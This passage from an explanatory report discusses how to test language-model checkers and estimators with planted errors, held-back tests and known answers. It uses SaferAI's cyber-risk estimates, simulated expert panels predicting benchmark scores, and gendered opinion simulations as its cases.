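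Planted errors can also test a person or a model that reviews answers. Murray and colleagues tried this with a cybersecurity expert who was reviewing their estimates. The estimates included twelve probabilities in a scenario about a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. They changed three probabilities and rewrote the reasons to match. They warned the expert that the scenario might contain false values but didn't say which ones.

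| Step in the attack | Original best estimate | Altered estimate | Expert's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running malicious code on the victim's machines | 50% | 85% | "Probably a little high"; suggested 60% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 90% | "A little high, too" |
| Collecting files to use for extortion | 90% | 25% | Did not expect this to be a significant obstacle |

Murray and colleagues conclude that the expert's view was closer to the original in all three cases. This is clear for the first case, where the expert's 60% is much nearer to the original 50% than to the false 85%. It is also clear for the third, where the false reason was that cloud storage keeps logs of large file transfers, and the expert replied that logs only help if somebody reviews them. The second response is harder to interpret, because an expert who thinks 90% is a little high might have 85% in mind,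 which is closer to the false 90% than to the original 70%.

The paper gives the expert's comments on the three altered estimates but not on the other nine, so it is hard to tell how selective the objections were. A reviewer who objected to all twelve would catch the three altered ones, and one who objected to six at random would catch all three about 9% of the time. The warning probably made the expert more suspicious than a reviewer would normally be. With one expert and three altered estimates, the experiment shows that this kind of review can catch large errors, but not how often it does.

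Dong and colleagues tested a checker on many more cases. They were building IFEVAL++, a set of prompts that tests whether models still follow instructions when the wording or details change slightly. A language model wrote the new versions, and some could be flawed, for example because an added instruction contradicted the original one, so they had another model, GPT-5-mini, check each version. To test this checker, they told the writing model to put errors in 900 prompts on purpose, and the checker caught 898 of them.

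That figure is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers had used the same 900 cases to improve the checker's instructions. Whenever it missed an error, they could revise the instructions until it caught that one. The high score shows that the revisions worked on those cases, but the instructions might have become suited to their particular errors. The checker then caught 2,997 of 3,000 further flawed cases, which is much better evidence because those errors had played no part in the revisions. However, if the same model wrote both sets of errors, the new ones may resemble the first 900 more than they resemble unintended mistakes.

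A checker that rejects everything would catch every flawed case, so a tester also has to include sound cases. Dong and colleagues designed their checker to err toward rejecting prompts. They report a precision of 90.0% on the 541 original prompts, which seems to mean that it accepted about nine in ten. They say many of the prompts it rejected really were flawed or ambiguous.

The need for sound cases is clearer in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), which removed facts from medical notes and asked language models to compare each note with a transcript of the consultation. Two versions of the checker flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with a missing fact, but also about 32% of the complete notes, so a flag was weak evidence that a fact was missing. To account for such false alarms, *EngTrace* (2025) shows the checker the original and altered versions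 of a step in an engineering solution separately, and counts a catch only if the checker flags the altered version but not the original. By this standard, four model judges caught at most about a third of the errors in which a rule or formula was wrong.

The tester must also make sure that the planted error is there. Fox and colleagues tried 126 times to remove every trace of a fact from a note and succeeded only 71 times. The other attempts failed mostly because the fact still appeared elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. The checker's reason is also worth recording, because a checker can reject a faulty claim for a reason other than its fault. *From Prose to Properties* (2026), which tests whether checkers can find faults in research claims, therefore counts correct verdicts separately from detected faults.

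Planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tests a system that decides whether to withhold a model's answers to questions about a database. The system withheld every planted error of the kinds that fixed rules could detect, and 70% to 90% of the kinds that needed a language model's judgement. But it withheld only 43.7% of the model's own wrong answers. The figures for planted errors also somewhat overstate how well the system detects them, since it withheld more than a third of the same answers before the errors were added.

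Planted errors are therefore better for finding out which kinds of mistake a checker misses than for estimating how many it will catch in use. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), the standard grader for a set of simulated medical tasks caught 91% of planted errors but accepted all 38 runs in which the AI system had skipped a laboratory check. A set of fixed rules caught only 71% of the errors and a majority vote of language models caught 87%, but the two combined caught 97%.

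### Tuning a prompt until the tests pass

Suppose someone at the company responds to the failures in the worked example by adding four instructions to the prompt: rate fire drills below 10, rate any death at least 80, treat a 200-litre spill as serious, and ignore the weather and routine work. The model now passes all ten tests in the working set, up from six.

Suppose the model had also passed six of the ten held-back tests before the new instructions were added. In one of the four it failed, it rated a first-aid exercise with actors covered in fake blood at 45. It still gives that rating, because the new instruction mentions only fire drills. It also still rates a small and a large ammonia leak nearly the same, and still gives a higher rating to a forklift report with a long list of equipment. Only the instruction about deaths was general enough to help, so the held-back score rises from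 six to seven. These results are invented too, but they show how a model can get a perfect score on the working set and still have the faults that the tests were meant to find.

A pass is evidence because a bad prompt would probably have failed. If someone keeps editing until every test passes, a bad prompt will pass eventually too. This can happen even if nobody writes instructions for particular cases. Suppose someone tries 20 prompts, each of which has a 70% chance of passing each of ten tests, and all the results are independent. Any one prompt has only a 3% chance of passing all ten, but there is a 44% chance that at least one of the 20 will:

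1 − (1 − 0.7¹⁰)²⁰ ≈ 0.44

Mitra and Mahmud measured the effect by having one language model rewrite the prompt given to another. The second model had to decide whether pieces of evidence were hearsay under US law. It got 44 of 64 test questions right with the original prompt. The score rose to 47 when the rewriting model had no access to the test questions, and to 61 when it had access to both the questions and the second model's answers. Most of the improvement to 61 would probably not have carried over to new questions.

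Their main experiments, which kept the final test questions hidden, show a smaller gap. Across 17 rewritten prompts, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 percentage points on the questions used to choose between prompts and by 5.2 points on the hidden ones. In one case, though, the score rose from 19 to 24 out of 25 on the visible questions but only from 35 to 36 out of 49 on the hidden ones.

So tuning can produce real improvements, and held-back tests help show how large they are. These tests work best when they differ from the working set in subject as well as wording. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) describes a prompt chosen using 24 research tasks and then tested on 500 others that shared no topic with any task used in the tuning. The average score on the 500 tasks rose from 0.702 with the original prompt to 0.781 with the new one, a clear improvement but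 a smaller one than on the 24 tasks.

A small working set can also make it hard to choose between prompts. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts each got 16 of 24 examples right, but their accuracy differed by about 8 percentage points on 120 held-back examples.

Held-back tests are useful only while the people editing the prompt learn nothing from them. If the company sees that the first-aid exercise failed and adds an instruction about exercises, that case joins the working set. Even the score alone reveals something about the tests if the company checks it after every edit and keeps the highest-scoring prompt. It is better to use the held-back tests once, when the prompt is finished, and to write new ones if the result leads to more editing.

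A test that a sensible system should fail can also reveal a problem. One of the 47 test cases for the contract-checking system in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* mistakenly required it to report an ordinary full stop as a fatal violation. No sensible system would do this, so a perfect score would have meant that something had gone wrong. The company could add such a test deliberately, for example by wrongly recording that the toner report should score at least 60. If a new prompt passes that test, somebody has probably fitted the prompt to the recorded answers.

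### Rerunning the tests after a change

The company should rerun the working set whenever it changes the prompt, because an edit that improves answers on one task can make them worse on another. Commey added general rules to the prompts of Qwen 2.5, a small model, and counted how many of its answers met every requirement. The number rose from 4 to 22 of 30 on a task that required extracting information in a strict format, but fell from 26 to 9 of 30 on one that required answering from given sources and citing them.

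Such changes can cancel out in the total score, so the company should compare the results case by case. In one of Mitra and Mahmud's experiments, a new prompt corrected eight wrong answers and spoiled nine right ones, but the number of correct answers only fell from 35 to 34.

The tests also need to be rerun when the model version changes, since even ratings of gold items can drift from one version to the next. Commey points out that providers sometimes update a model without clearly announcing it, so it makes sense to rerun the tests at regular intervals too. GitHub records the versions of the prompt, model and test data for every run, and changes one major thing at a time. If the prompt and model both changed at once and the drill report started to fail, nobody could tell which change caused it.

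The company can still use tests it has already used for tuning to detect changes after an update, although they give little reason to trust a prompt that someone edited until it passed them. If the model passed the drill test last month and fails it repeatedly after an update, the company should find out what changed before it rates any more reports.

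## What have these tests shown about risk estimates made by models?

The safety officers could set a limit for the toner report because they understood everything that had happened. Someone who asks a model how likely a cyberattack is to succeed has far less to compare the answer with. Anyone can score an election forecast once the votes are counted, but the chance that a certain kind of attacker gets past a certain kind of defence is a rate under assumed conditions, as Lorenz and Fritz explain in *Scalable Delphi* (2026). One attack could succeed whether the rate is 10% or 90%, and nobody can repeat it a thousand times to find out which is closer.

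Records of past attacks help only a little. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) note in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* that attackers publish very little about their failures and that victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations. Victims also can't report attacks they never noticed.

That paper comes from SaferAI, an organisation that is trying to quantify the harm AI could cause. It calculates the yearly damage from one kind of attack by multiplying four estimates: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. The researchers first estimate these for a world without AI. Then they estimate how each would change if the attackers had an AI system of a given ability, defined by the hardest task it can solve in a set of security exercises. They use two such sets, BountyBench,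 which has 40 real software flaws, and Cybench, which has 40 competition problems. Stanford CRFM's *Cybench* (2024) measures a problem's difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve it, which ranges from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours.

Experts take a long time to make these estimates. For a single scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company, SaferAI needed estimates of ten quantities at each of five levels of AI ability, so each expert had to make 50 estimates and then review them after a group discussion. SaferAI approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. According to *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a post by the project's team, the exercise cost about $10,000 and took eight weeks. SaferAI had eight more scenarios, so it used a language model to make those estimates.

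### SaferAI's four checks

SaferAI's estimator is a language model that answers as five invented security experts with different backgrounds. The team ran four checks before using it widely. Murray and colleagues summarise the results in a few lines of the methodology paper and leave the designs and figures to a technical report by Quarks and colleagues (2025).

| What SaferAI checked | Expected result | Reported result |
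|---|---|---|
| Task difficulty | From a description of a Cybench problem, the model can predict how long the first human team took | It picked up differences in difficulty |
| AI ability | The estimated risk rises as the AI can solve harder tasks | It rose |
| Attacker and defender strength | The estimate moves steadily in the right direction when either changes | It did |
| Human panels | The estimates follow the same trend as the experts' | They were close to one of two groups |

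The difficulty check is the only one of the four that compares the model's judgments with a measured outcome. It is useful because an estimator that can't tell an easy security problem from a hard one shouldn't be relied on to estimate what an AI system could do with either. But the check uses competition problems, and an estimator can judge those well and still estimate poorly how often real attacks succeed.

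The checks on AI ability and on attacker and defender strength are directional tests. They rule out an estimator that gives the same answer whatever the evidence. However, the ability check may have been easy to pass, because SaferAI's procedure gives the estimator the fastest human team's time as an indication of the task's difficulty. A model could pass by giving higher estimates for longer times, without understanding what the tasks involved.

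The team also checked the estimates for coherence by taking AI systems with known scores on both Cybench and BountyBench and asking for two estimates of each system's effect on risk, one from each score. The two estimates should be close because they describe the same system, and they were always within 3.6 percentage points of each other. An estimator whose answers always stayed close to the no-AI figure would also do well on this check, so the result is more convincing alongside the evidence that the estimates vary with the AI system's ability.

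### Two human panels that disagreed

The human panels used in one of the four checks disagreed with each other. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, had two panels of security experts estimate the chance that attackers succeed in developing a malicious program. The experts started from an assumed 25% chance without AI and gave a new estimate for each of five levels of AI ability. Lorenz and Fritz calculate that the panels' estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average, with Panel B consistently below Panel A.

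When experts are this far apart, an estimator can look good by matching either group, and this seems to have happened. In the cyber report, Murray and colleagues describe SaferAI's estimator as consistent with the more conservative experts. Lorenz and Fritz put the same questions to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and found its estimates close to those of Panel A, the panel with the higher estimates. GPT-5.1 was 5.0 points from Panel A on average, so it must have been at least 11.6 points from Panel B. If both studies used the same two panels, as seems likely, the two model-based estimators each matched a different panel.

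Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 differed from Panel A by 12.8 points and its estimates were generally higher, which puts it even further from Panel B. Yet both models and both panels gave steadily higher estimates as the tasks became harder. A directional test checks only this order, so it would not detect their disagreement about the level of the estimates.

A problem called "Unbreakable" shows why the level matters. The models estimated 51% to 61% for it, and the human panels 30% to 39%. The experts had pointed out that teams took a long time over it even though it was not technically very hard. Lorenz and Fritz suggest that this may explain the models' higher figures. If so, the experts had noticed that the measure of difficulty was misleading here, but the models' estimates did not reflect this.

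### The comparison with nine experts

For the scenario that cost $10,000, Murray and colleagues made a more detailed comparison by running their estimator, by then based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the same quantities that the nine experts had estimated. Its probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities without an upper limit, such as the number of attackers, were often lower than the experts', by as much as 70%.

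These gaps grow when SaferAI multiplies the quantities together. Suppose the estimator puts the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage each 55% below the experts' figures. Even if both give the same chance of success, the estimator's product is then 0.45³, or about 9%, of the experts'. In SaferAI's results, the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. Close agreement on probabilities is therefore weak evidence of agreement on the final figure a decision-maker would look at.

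The estimator may have been cautious for a reason. Its written explanations often expressed doubt that an AI system able to solve every Cybench problem would be much use in a real attack, because Cybench consists only of competition problems. A human expert could hold the same view, and nobody has the data to show that it is wrong.

Total risk rose steadily with the difficulty of the tasks that the AI could solve in the human panel's estimates, but went up and down in the model's. Some of the model's individual estimates were also lower for a harder task than for an easier one. According to the prompt, the AI could solve all tasks up to and including the one described, so a harder task meant a more capable AI, which should not make attackers less dangerous.

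This can be consistent with the earlier checks, in which the estimates moved sensibly. The summary of the ability check reports a positive relationship, which a series such as 30, 38, 36, 45, 60 would satisfy. That series trends clearly upward but breaks the rule once, between 38 and 36. The ability check also covered one step of an attack, while the later comparison combined ten quantities. Dips that are hardly visible in single estimates can become obvious in the total. For example, if four factors each fall by 5% between one task and the next, their product falls by about 19%.

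How the model received the questions probably matters too. As Murray and colleagues acknowledge, the human experts could see all the task descriptions and make their answers consistent. When Lorenz and Fritz let their simulated experts see their own earlier answers, the models' estimates also rose steadily. Andrews and Sarkar similarly found that stock forecasts were nearly coherent when the model answered all the questions in one request. Keeping estimates in order is an easier test when a model can see its previous answer, because it only needs to write a larger number.

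The expected order might also be wrong. A long, tedious task can take the fastest team many hours without being hard. BountyBench had no such times, so SaferAI combined four rankings made with a language model and had an expert check a sample. If a task is easier than its rank implies, an estimator that rates the AI from the task's description will give a lower figure, and the test will count this as an error. SaferAI suggests that its estimator may have reflected the tasks' difficulty more accurately than the ranking.

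The experts did not pass every test either. One gave the same estimate for all the tasks linked to one quantity. Another seems to have overlooked the no-AI figure and gave a number three times lower, though AI was supposed to be helping the attackers. Averaging the estimates of nine people tends to hide such errors. The kinds of test the company wrote for its severity ratings would easily catch them, so it may be worth running the same tests on human experts before treating their answers as a standard.

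### When help from AI seemed to lower the risk

In two of the nine scenarios, SaferAI's model-based estimates implied that attackers with the best AI of late 2025 would do less damage than attackers without any. These scenarios were spying by the most capable states and ransom attacks on large companies. An attacker who finds a tool unhelpful can stop using it, so a fall in risk is surprising. The estimator's explanations were that AI tools can mislead their users and get in the way.

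Murray and colleagues give another cause, which has more to do with arithmetic. SaferAI converts each best guess and range into a distribution and uses its average. In simplified form, the average for a quantity is

(lowest value + 4 × best guess + highest value) ÷ 6

SaferAI found that its estimator often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original no-AI estimates, even though the prompt included the original ranges. This can lower the estimated risk even when the best guess stays the same. For example, if the no-AI estimate for the number of attackers is 10, with a range from 4 to 100, the average is 24. If the estimator also gives a best guess of 10 but a range from 8 to 12, the average drops to 10, and the estimated risk falls by more than half.

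One cybersecurity expert reviewed all the estimator's values for implausible ones. Someone who looked mainly at the best guesses would have seen nothing odd in this example. A known-answer test could reveal the problem before the researchers run any scenario. They would ask the estimator about an AI system that can't solve even the easiest task, for which the correct answer is the no-AI estimate, including its range. An estimator that returns 10 with a range from 8 to 12 fails this test.

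### Predicting scores that are already known

Lorenz and Fritz wanted tests with measured answers. Their system follows the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, read an anonymous summary of one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. Language models replace both the experts and the person who writes the summary. Running SaferAI's ransom scenario this way with GPT-5.1 cost about $11 and took 11 minutes.

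Under one proposed standard, any reliable estimator must meet two conditions. First, on similar questions with known answers, its estimates must be close to the truth, and its stated probabilities must match how often the events happen. Second, its estimates must move in the right direction when it receives relevant information and become less accurate when that information is removed. Failing either condition disqualifies an estimator under this standard, while agreement with human experts counts only as supporting evidence, since experts can be wrong.

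As known answers, the researchers used published scores of AI agents, which are language models equipped with software that lets them carry out tasks. Cybench listed the share of its problems that each of 20 agents had solved. The researchers hid each agent's score in turn, showed the panel the other 19 scores and a description of every agent, and asked for the missing score. They did the same with the 23 agents on CyberGym, a set of 1,507 software flaws. For BountyBench, which had three scores for each of ten agents, for finding, exploiting and repairing flaws, they hid one of the 30 scores at a time. For each prediction, they averaged one answer from each of five simulated experts.

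The table shows the correlation between predicted and true scores (1 means a perfect straight-line relationship) and the average error in percentage points. The last column gives the error from using the other agents' average score as the prediction.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.1: correlation | GPT-5.1: error | Claude Opus 4.1: correlation | Claude Opus 4.1: error | Error from using the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
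| BountyBench | 0.97 | 5.7 | 0.95 | 6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 0.97 | 4.5 | 0.98 | 4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 0.91 | 5.6 | 0.93 | 4.9 | 16.7 |

The BountyBench correlation of 0.97 somewhat overstates how well the models estimated risk. Agents repaired between 25% and 90% of the flaws but found at most 12.5% of them, so anyone who knows which kind of task a score belongs to can make a fair guess. Using the average for each kind of task gives a correlation of 0.79. When Lorenz and Fritz looked within one kind of task at a time, the panels' correlation averaged 0.71, which is still a real relationship but a much weaker one.

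The simulated experts also gave a plausible range with each prediction. These ranges contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark, so they are not near-certain limits.

To test how the panel responded to evidence, the researchers removed the names and descriptions of the agents and benchmarks, leaving only the numbers. The correlation fell from 0.97 to −0.22 on Cybench and from 0.92 to −0.40 on CyberGym. On BountyBench, the correlation within each kind of task fell from 0.71 to 0.30. Telling the panel who the agents were restored most of the accuracy, while describing only the benchmark made hardly any difference.

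A negative correlation looks worse than guessing, but it is what one would expect from a panel that knows nothing. Suppose *n* scores add up to *S*, and the panel always answers with the average of the ones it can see. When the hidden score is *x*, its answer is

(*S* − *x*) ÷ (*n* − 1)

The average of the remaining scores falls as the hidden score *x* rises, and the correlation between the two is exactly −1. A panel that has no useful information and leans toward that average will therefore have a negative correlation with the hidden scores. The negative figures are consistent with this explanation.

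### Could the models have remembered the scores?

The accuracy depends heavily on the names, so the models might have read the scores during training. Lorenz and Fritz tested this in several ways. BountyBench and CyberGym came out after the two models' training data ended, so the models can't have learned those results. Early Cybench results came out before then, but when the researchers asked for each agent's Cybench score without showing any others, GPT-5.1 was wrong by 18.9 points on average and Claude Opus 4.1 by 13.4. These errors are several times larger than those in the main test, and GPT-5.1 did hardly better than it would have by always guessing the average.

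A further check covered only agents whose Cybench results appeared after each model's training data ended, which left 11 agents for GPT-5.1 and 8 for Claude Opus 4.1. The errors rose slightly, from 4.5 to 5.3 points for GPT-5.1 and from 4.9 to 6.7 for Claude Opus 4.1, but chance could produce increases of this size. Memorised scores therefore can't explain much of the result.

General knowledge of which systems are stronger could explain more of it. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that Cybench scores rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. Newer models therefore usually score higher, and a panel could often tell from the names which model is newer, even if that model came out after the panel's training ended.

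One simple way to estimate the scores of the nine Claude models among the 20 Cybench agents is to order them by version number, with the smaller Sonnet ahead of the larger Opus where the number is the same. Each model's estimated score is then the average of its two neighbours' scores, or its only neighbour's score at either end of the order.

| Claude model | Actual score (%) | Estimate from neighbours (%) |
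|---|---|---|
| 3 Opus | 10.0 | 17.5 |
| 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5 | 15.0 |
| 3.7 Sonnet | 20.0 | 26.3 |
| 4 Sonnet | 35.0 | 29.0 |
| 4 Opus | 38.0 | 36.5 |
| 4.1 Opus | 38.0 | 49.0 |
| 4.5 Sonnet | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| 4.5 Opus | 82.0 | 76.5 |
| 4.6 Opus | 93.0 | 82.0 |

The average error is 5.7 points, compared with 26 points for using the average of the other eight. The rule uses no knowledge of security, yet its accuracy is close to that of the panels across all 20 agents. The comparison is a little unfair to the panels, since they also had to place models from other companies, whose version numbers don't line up. But it suggests that a panel could do well on much of this test just by knowing the order in which companies released their products.

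Some of the descriptions also hinted at the answer. The Cybench description of Claude 4 Opus said that its "higher success rate" suggested better reasoning about security, and the one for Gemini 1.5 Pro referred to its "lower success". These phrases give a panel information about the number it is supposed to predict, but it is unclear how much they contributed.

The panels' explanations are also an unreliable guide to the information behind their estimates. In an example that Lorenz and Fritz quote, a simulated expert wrote that GPT-4o was weaker than several Claude models but "clearly stronger than o3-mini", and settled on about 30%. In the paper's benchmark data, GPT-4o scored 12.5%, well below o3-mini's 22.5%, even though the explanation reads like an informed comparison.

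The predictions show that these models can combine a set of scores with general knowledge about AI systems to estimate a hidden score far better than a crude average does. In a real risk estimate, the model may get one rough figure for a world without AI, rather than 19 measured attack rates from which to work out the twentieth. It then has to decide how far to move from that figure, and the hidden-score test provides little evidence of how well it does this.

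### Where models and experts differ most

The comparisons with human panels come closer to testing it. Across three expert studies, Lorenz and Fritz found that the models' estimates were usually close to the experts' when the answer lay near a known starting figure, and differed more when the estimate had to move further from it. The differences were especially large for counts. The table shows the median estimates in the ransom scenario for an AI system that can solve the hardest Cybench task used, after the panels had seen a summary of one another's answers. The last row is the product of the two medians, which is a rough total.

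| Quantity | Without AI | Experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker each year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Attempts in total | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

GPT-5.1's estimates are somewhat below the experts', while Claude Opus 4.1's are about 13 times above them. SaferAI's estimator, which used a third model, was also often too low on such quantities by the experts' standard. A user can't correct for this with a uniform adjustment, such as doubling every count, because the direction of the error depends on the model.

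The two models' written reasons did not explain why their estimates differed. Both included the same obstacles, such as law enforcement and a market that can support only a limited number of criminals, but the models assigned those obstacles very different numbers. A reviewer who checked only whether the reasoning was sensible would have approved both.

The models had similar trouble with projections far into the future. In a 2019 study by Bamber and colleagues, ice-sheet experts estimated how much melting ice would add to sea levels. Lorenz and Fritz repeated the study with models and describe the results as close to the experts' for the near future, but even for 2050, both models gave about 65 millimetres under strong warming, roughly half the experts' 120. For 2300, Claude Opus 4.1 came near the experts' estimate while GPT-5.1 stayed at about half of it, and the models' medians differed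 by a factor of 2.6. The original study was published before the models' training ended, so it may have been in their training data, but if it was, it did not bring their estimates into line with the experts'.

This study also made it possible to check whether the model's estimates moved in the right direction when it got new evidence. The researchers gave GPT-5.1 measurements from after 2018, which showed ice loss very close to its earlier trend, and the model's estimates fell by 11% to 28%. A decrease is sensible, but nobody can say yet whether it was the right size, and Lorenz and Fritz don't claim that it was.

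Disagreement among simulated experts is only a partial warning that an answer is uncertain. In the ransom scenario, the first-round estimates of different experts simulated by the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points, while those of the same expert simulated by different models differed by 4.8. After the panels read the summary, the first difference fell to 0.5 points and the second only to 4.4. Five experts simulated by one model are therefore a poor substitute for five people. Comparing the first answers of several different models gives a better idea of how uncertain an estimate is.

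### The ransom question

The models and the experts also seemed to disagree about the size of the ransom. Before attackers had help from AI, victims who paid a ransom paid $550,000 on average. The experts thought better AI would leave this average unchanged or raise it to as much as $750,000. Both model panels started far below it, at $180,000 or less. Help from AI should not cut the average ransom by two thirds, so the panels' estimates fell below the minimum implied by the no-AI average.

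Lorenz and Fritz read the models' reasoning and traced the gap to different readings of the question. According to the information sheet, 30% of victims pay, and those who do pay $550,000. The question was about the average ransom across all successful attacks. Four of the five simulated experts in each panel multiplied the two numbers and started from $165,000, the average when victims who pay nothing count as zero. The human experts all took the question to mean the average among victims who pay.

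The models' reading was reasonable and arguably closer to the wording. When the researchers specified that they wanted the amount paid by those who pay, the first estimates from all ten simulated experts were within 6% of $550,000. The table gives the first-round medians in thousands of dollars.

| AI ability | Experts | GPT-5.1, original question | GPT-5.1, clarified | Claude Opus 4.1, original question | Claude Opus 4.1, clarified |
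|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 550 | 180 | 575 | 175 | 575 |
| Second | 550 | 190 | 600 | 220 | 600 |
| Third | 578 | 205 | 625 | 320 | 680 |
| Fourth | 632 | 210 | 650 | 450 | 820 |
| Highest | 750 | 220 | 700 | 575 | 1,000 |

An order test would have missed the misunderstanding because the values in every column rise or stay level from top to bottom. The group discussion made the misunderstanding worse. One simulated expert on the Claude panel started from $550,000 and answered $575,000. After reading that its estimate was much higher than the others, it noted that it was an outlier and cut the figure to $275,000. Its counterpart on the GPT-5.1 panel kept its answer and correctly guessed that the others were mixing the size of the ransom with the chance of payment.

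The Claude panel's written explanations did not mention the cause. The multiplication appeared only in the more detailed record of the model's reasoning, so anyone who read just the explanations might have concluded that the model held odd beliefs about ransoms.

Human experts also often interpret even very narrow questions differently, according to a SaferAI team member's comment on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*. When an estimate breaks a limit, it therefore makes sense to check the question's wording before blaming the person or model that gave the estimate. One way is to ask for the starting figure first. If the respondent answers $165,000 and the tester has $550,000 in mind, the two have understood the question differently.

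On this question, a good starting figure was enough to get close to the experts' answers. Someone who ignored the AI's ability and always answered $550,000, a number from the information sheet, would have differed from the experts' first-round medians by 9% on average. GPT-5.1's clarified answers differed by 6% and Claude Opus 4.1's by 19%, so one model did slightly better than repeating that number and the other did worse. A comparison with experts should include this baseline, because otherwise a model gets credit for a figure that the researchers supplied.

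### Checking estimates against events

Agreement with experts can't show that an estimate is right if the experts are guessing too. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) list the difficulty of getting well-calibrated estimates from experts as one of the field's obstacles, and find no consensus on the best current methods. SaferAI's team says in *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* that it has not yet compared its risk models with data on real incidents.

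Some of the missing outcomes can be measured. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial in which 157 people attempted security exercises, half with AI tools and half without. The difference in success between the groups measures the effect of AI. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues say they would like to publish predictions for such trials before the results are known. Each result would then be a known answer that neither the model nor the experts could have looked up.

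RAND's trial participants stood in for less skilled attackers, but nobody can run a similar trial with a major state's intelligence services or with an AI system that doesn't exist yet. For these cases, SaferAI suggests watching for effects large enough to show up in security companies' records. One of its models predicts a substantial rise in a certain type of ransom attack per criminal group once AI systems can solve all of BountyBench. If AI systems reach that point and the attacks don't increase, the model is probably wrong somewhere. If the attacks do increase, the cause will be harder to establish, because AI systems and criminals' methods will both have changed by then.

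## What have these tests shown about simulated opinions and text labels?

Anyone with enough money can survey people about their opinions, whereas nobody can observe how often a future cyberattack will succeed. Teams often simulate opinions with a language model to save that money, and Neumann and colleagues designed their early checks for these simulations.

Their example comes from fact-checking. Fact-checkers see more claims than they can investigate, and they may want to start with those that could harm a particular group. Men and women often judge such harm differently, so the researchers told models to answer as a man or a woman and to rate from 1 to 6 how likely each claim was to harm some groups more than others.

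### Choosing the claims

The 160 claims include 26 gold items that are either obviously true, such as "Paris is located in France," or obviously false, such as "All diseases can be spread through radio waves." The remaining 134 come from fact-checking websites and cover nine topics, including sport, the weather, abortion and illegal immigration.

Neumann and colleagues used the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters, to predict which topics would divide men and women. In 2020, 51.4% of women and 42.8% of men said they would be upset if the Supreme Court reduced abortion rights. Men and women differed less on immigration policy, where the share choosing each answer differed by at most 3.7 percentage points.

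Both questions are about policy rather than the harm a claim can do, so they suggest that a gap should exist but not how large it should be. The researchers also collected ratings from 27 people, in which women rated the abortion claims 1.75 points higher than men did. For immigration the gap was 1.13 points, which is surprisingly large given how similar the policy views were. Men and women both rated the gold items close to 1. With so few raters, the sizes of the gaps are rough, but the ratings followed the expected pattern.

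### No gap on gold items, a gap on abortion

In the main test, a model's ratings as a man and as a woman should differ on abortion but not on the gold items. The table gives the average rating as a woman minus the average rating as a man. A difference counted as real if chance could not easily explain its size.

| Model | Gap on gold items | Gap on abortion | Expectation met |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 0.45 | 3.42 | Abortion only |
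| GPT-3.5, November 2023 | 0.36 | 2.05 | Abortion only |
| GPT-3.5, January 2024 | 0.72 | 2.37 | Abortion only |
| GPT-4 | 0.00 | 0.07 | Gold only |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.12 | 0.43 | Abortion only |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.11 | −0.10 | Neither |
| Llama 3 | −0.29 | 0.13 | Abortion only |
| Mistral Large | 0.03 | 0.53 | Gold only |
| Titan | 0.33 | 0.61 | Abortion only |

No model met both expectations. GPT-4 gave almost the same ratings as a man and as a woman whatever the claim, so it passed on the gold items for the same reason that a model that always answers 50 would pass an invariance test. The three versions of GPT-3.5 made the opposite mistake, and their ratings differed by gender throughout. The January 2024 version, for example, rated "Diamonds are very expensive" 1 as a man and 3.14 as a woman. A tester who used only gold items would have chosen GPT-4, and one who used only abortion claims might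 have chosen GPT-3.5.

The verdicts depend heavily on how the test defines a gap, though. Llama 3 met the abortion expectation with a gap of 0.13, which is smaller than the gap that made it fail on the gold items. Mistral's abortion gap was four times Llama 3's, but Mistral failed because the gap varied so much from claim to claim that chance could explain it. The test also had no upper limit, so the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 passed on abortion with a gap nearly twice the human one.

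Fixed limits would change which models pass. If a team accepted a gap of up to 0.25 on the gold items and required a gap of at least 0.4 on abortion, GPT-4.1 and Mistral would pass both tests. With limits of 0.5 and 1.0, only the two older versions of GPT-3.5 would pass. The finding that no model passes therefore depends partly on the rule. But none of the nine models resembled the human raters, who differed by 1.75 points on abortion and by almost nothing on the gold items.

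Comparison with human ratings on the other topics revealed the same two faults in the models. The GPT-3.5 versions exaggerated gender gaps on fairly uncontroversial topics such as entertainment, while the other six models understated them on nearly every divisive topic. At least in this study, the two tests gave a fair idea of whether each model would exaggerate or understate the gaps.

### Where the average person should stand

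Neumann and colleagues also asked each model for an average or neutral opinion, with no gender attached. Like the average severity for the day and night shifts, this rating should lie between those of the two groups. In other words, it has to satisfy

average = q × men's rating + (1 − q) × women's rating

where q is the share of men and lies between 0 and 1. The weak version of the test requires this on most claims in a topic but lets q change from one claim to the next. The strong version requires a single q for the whole topic.

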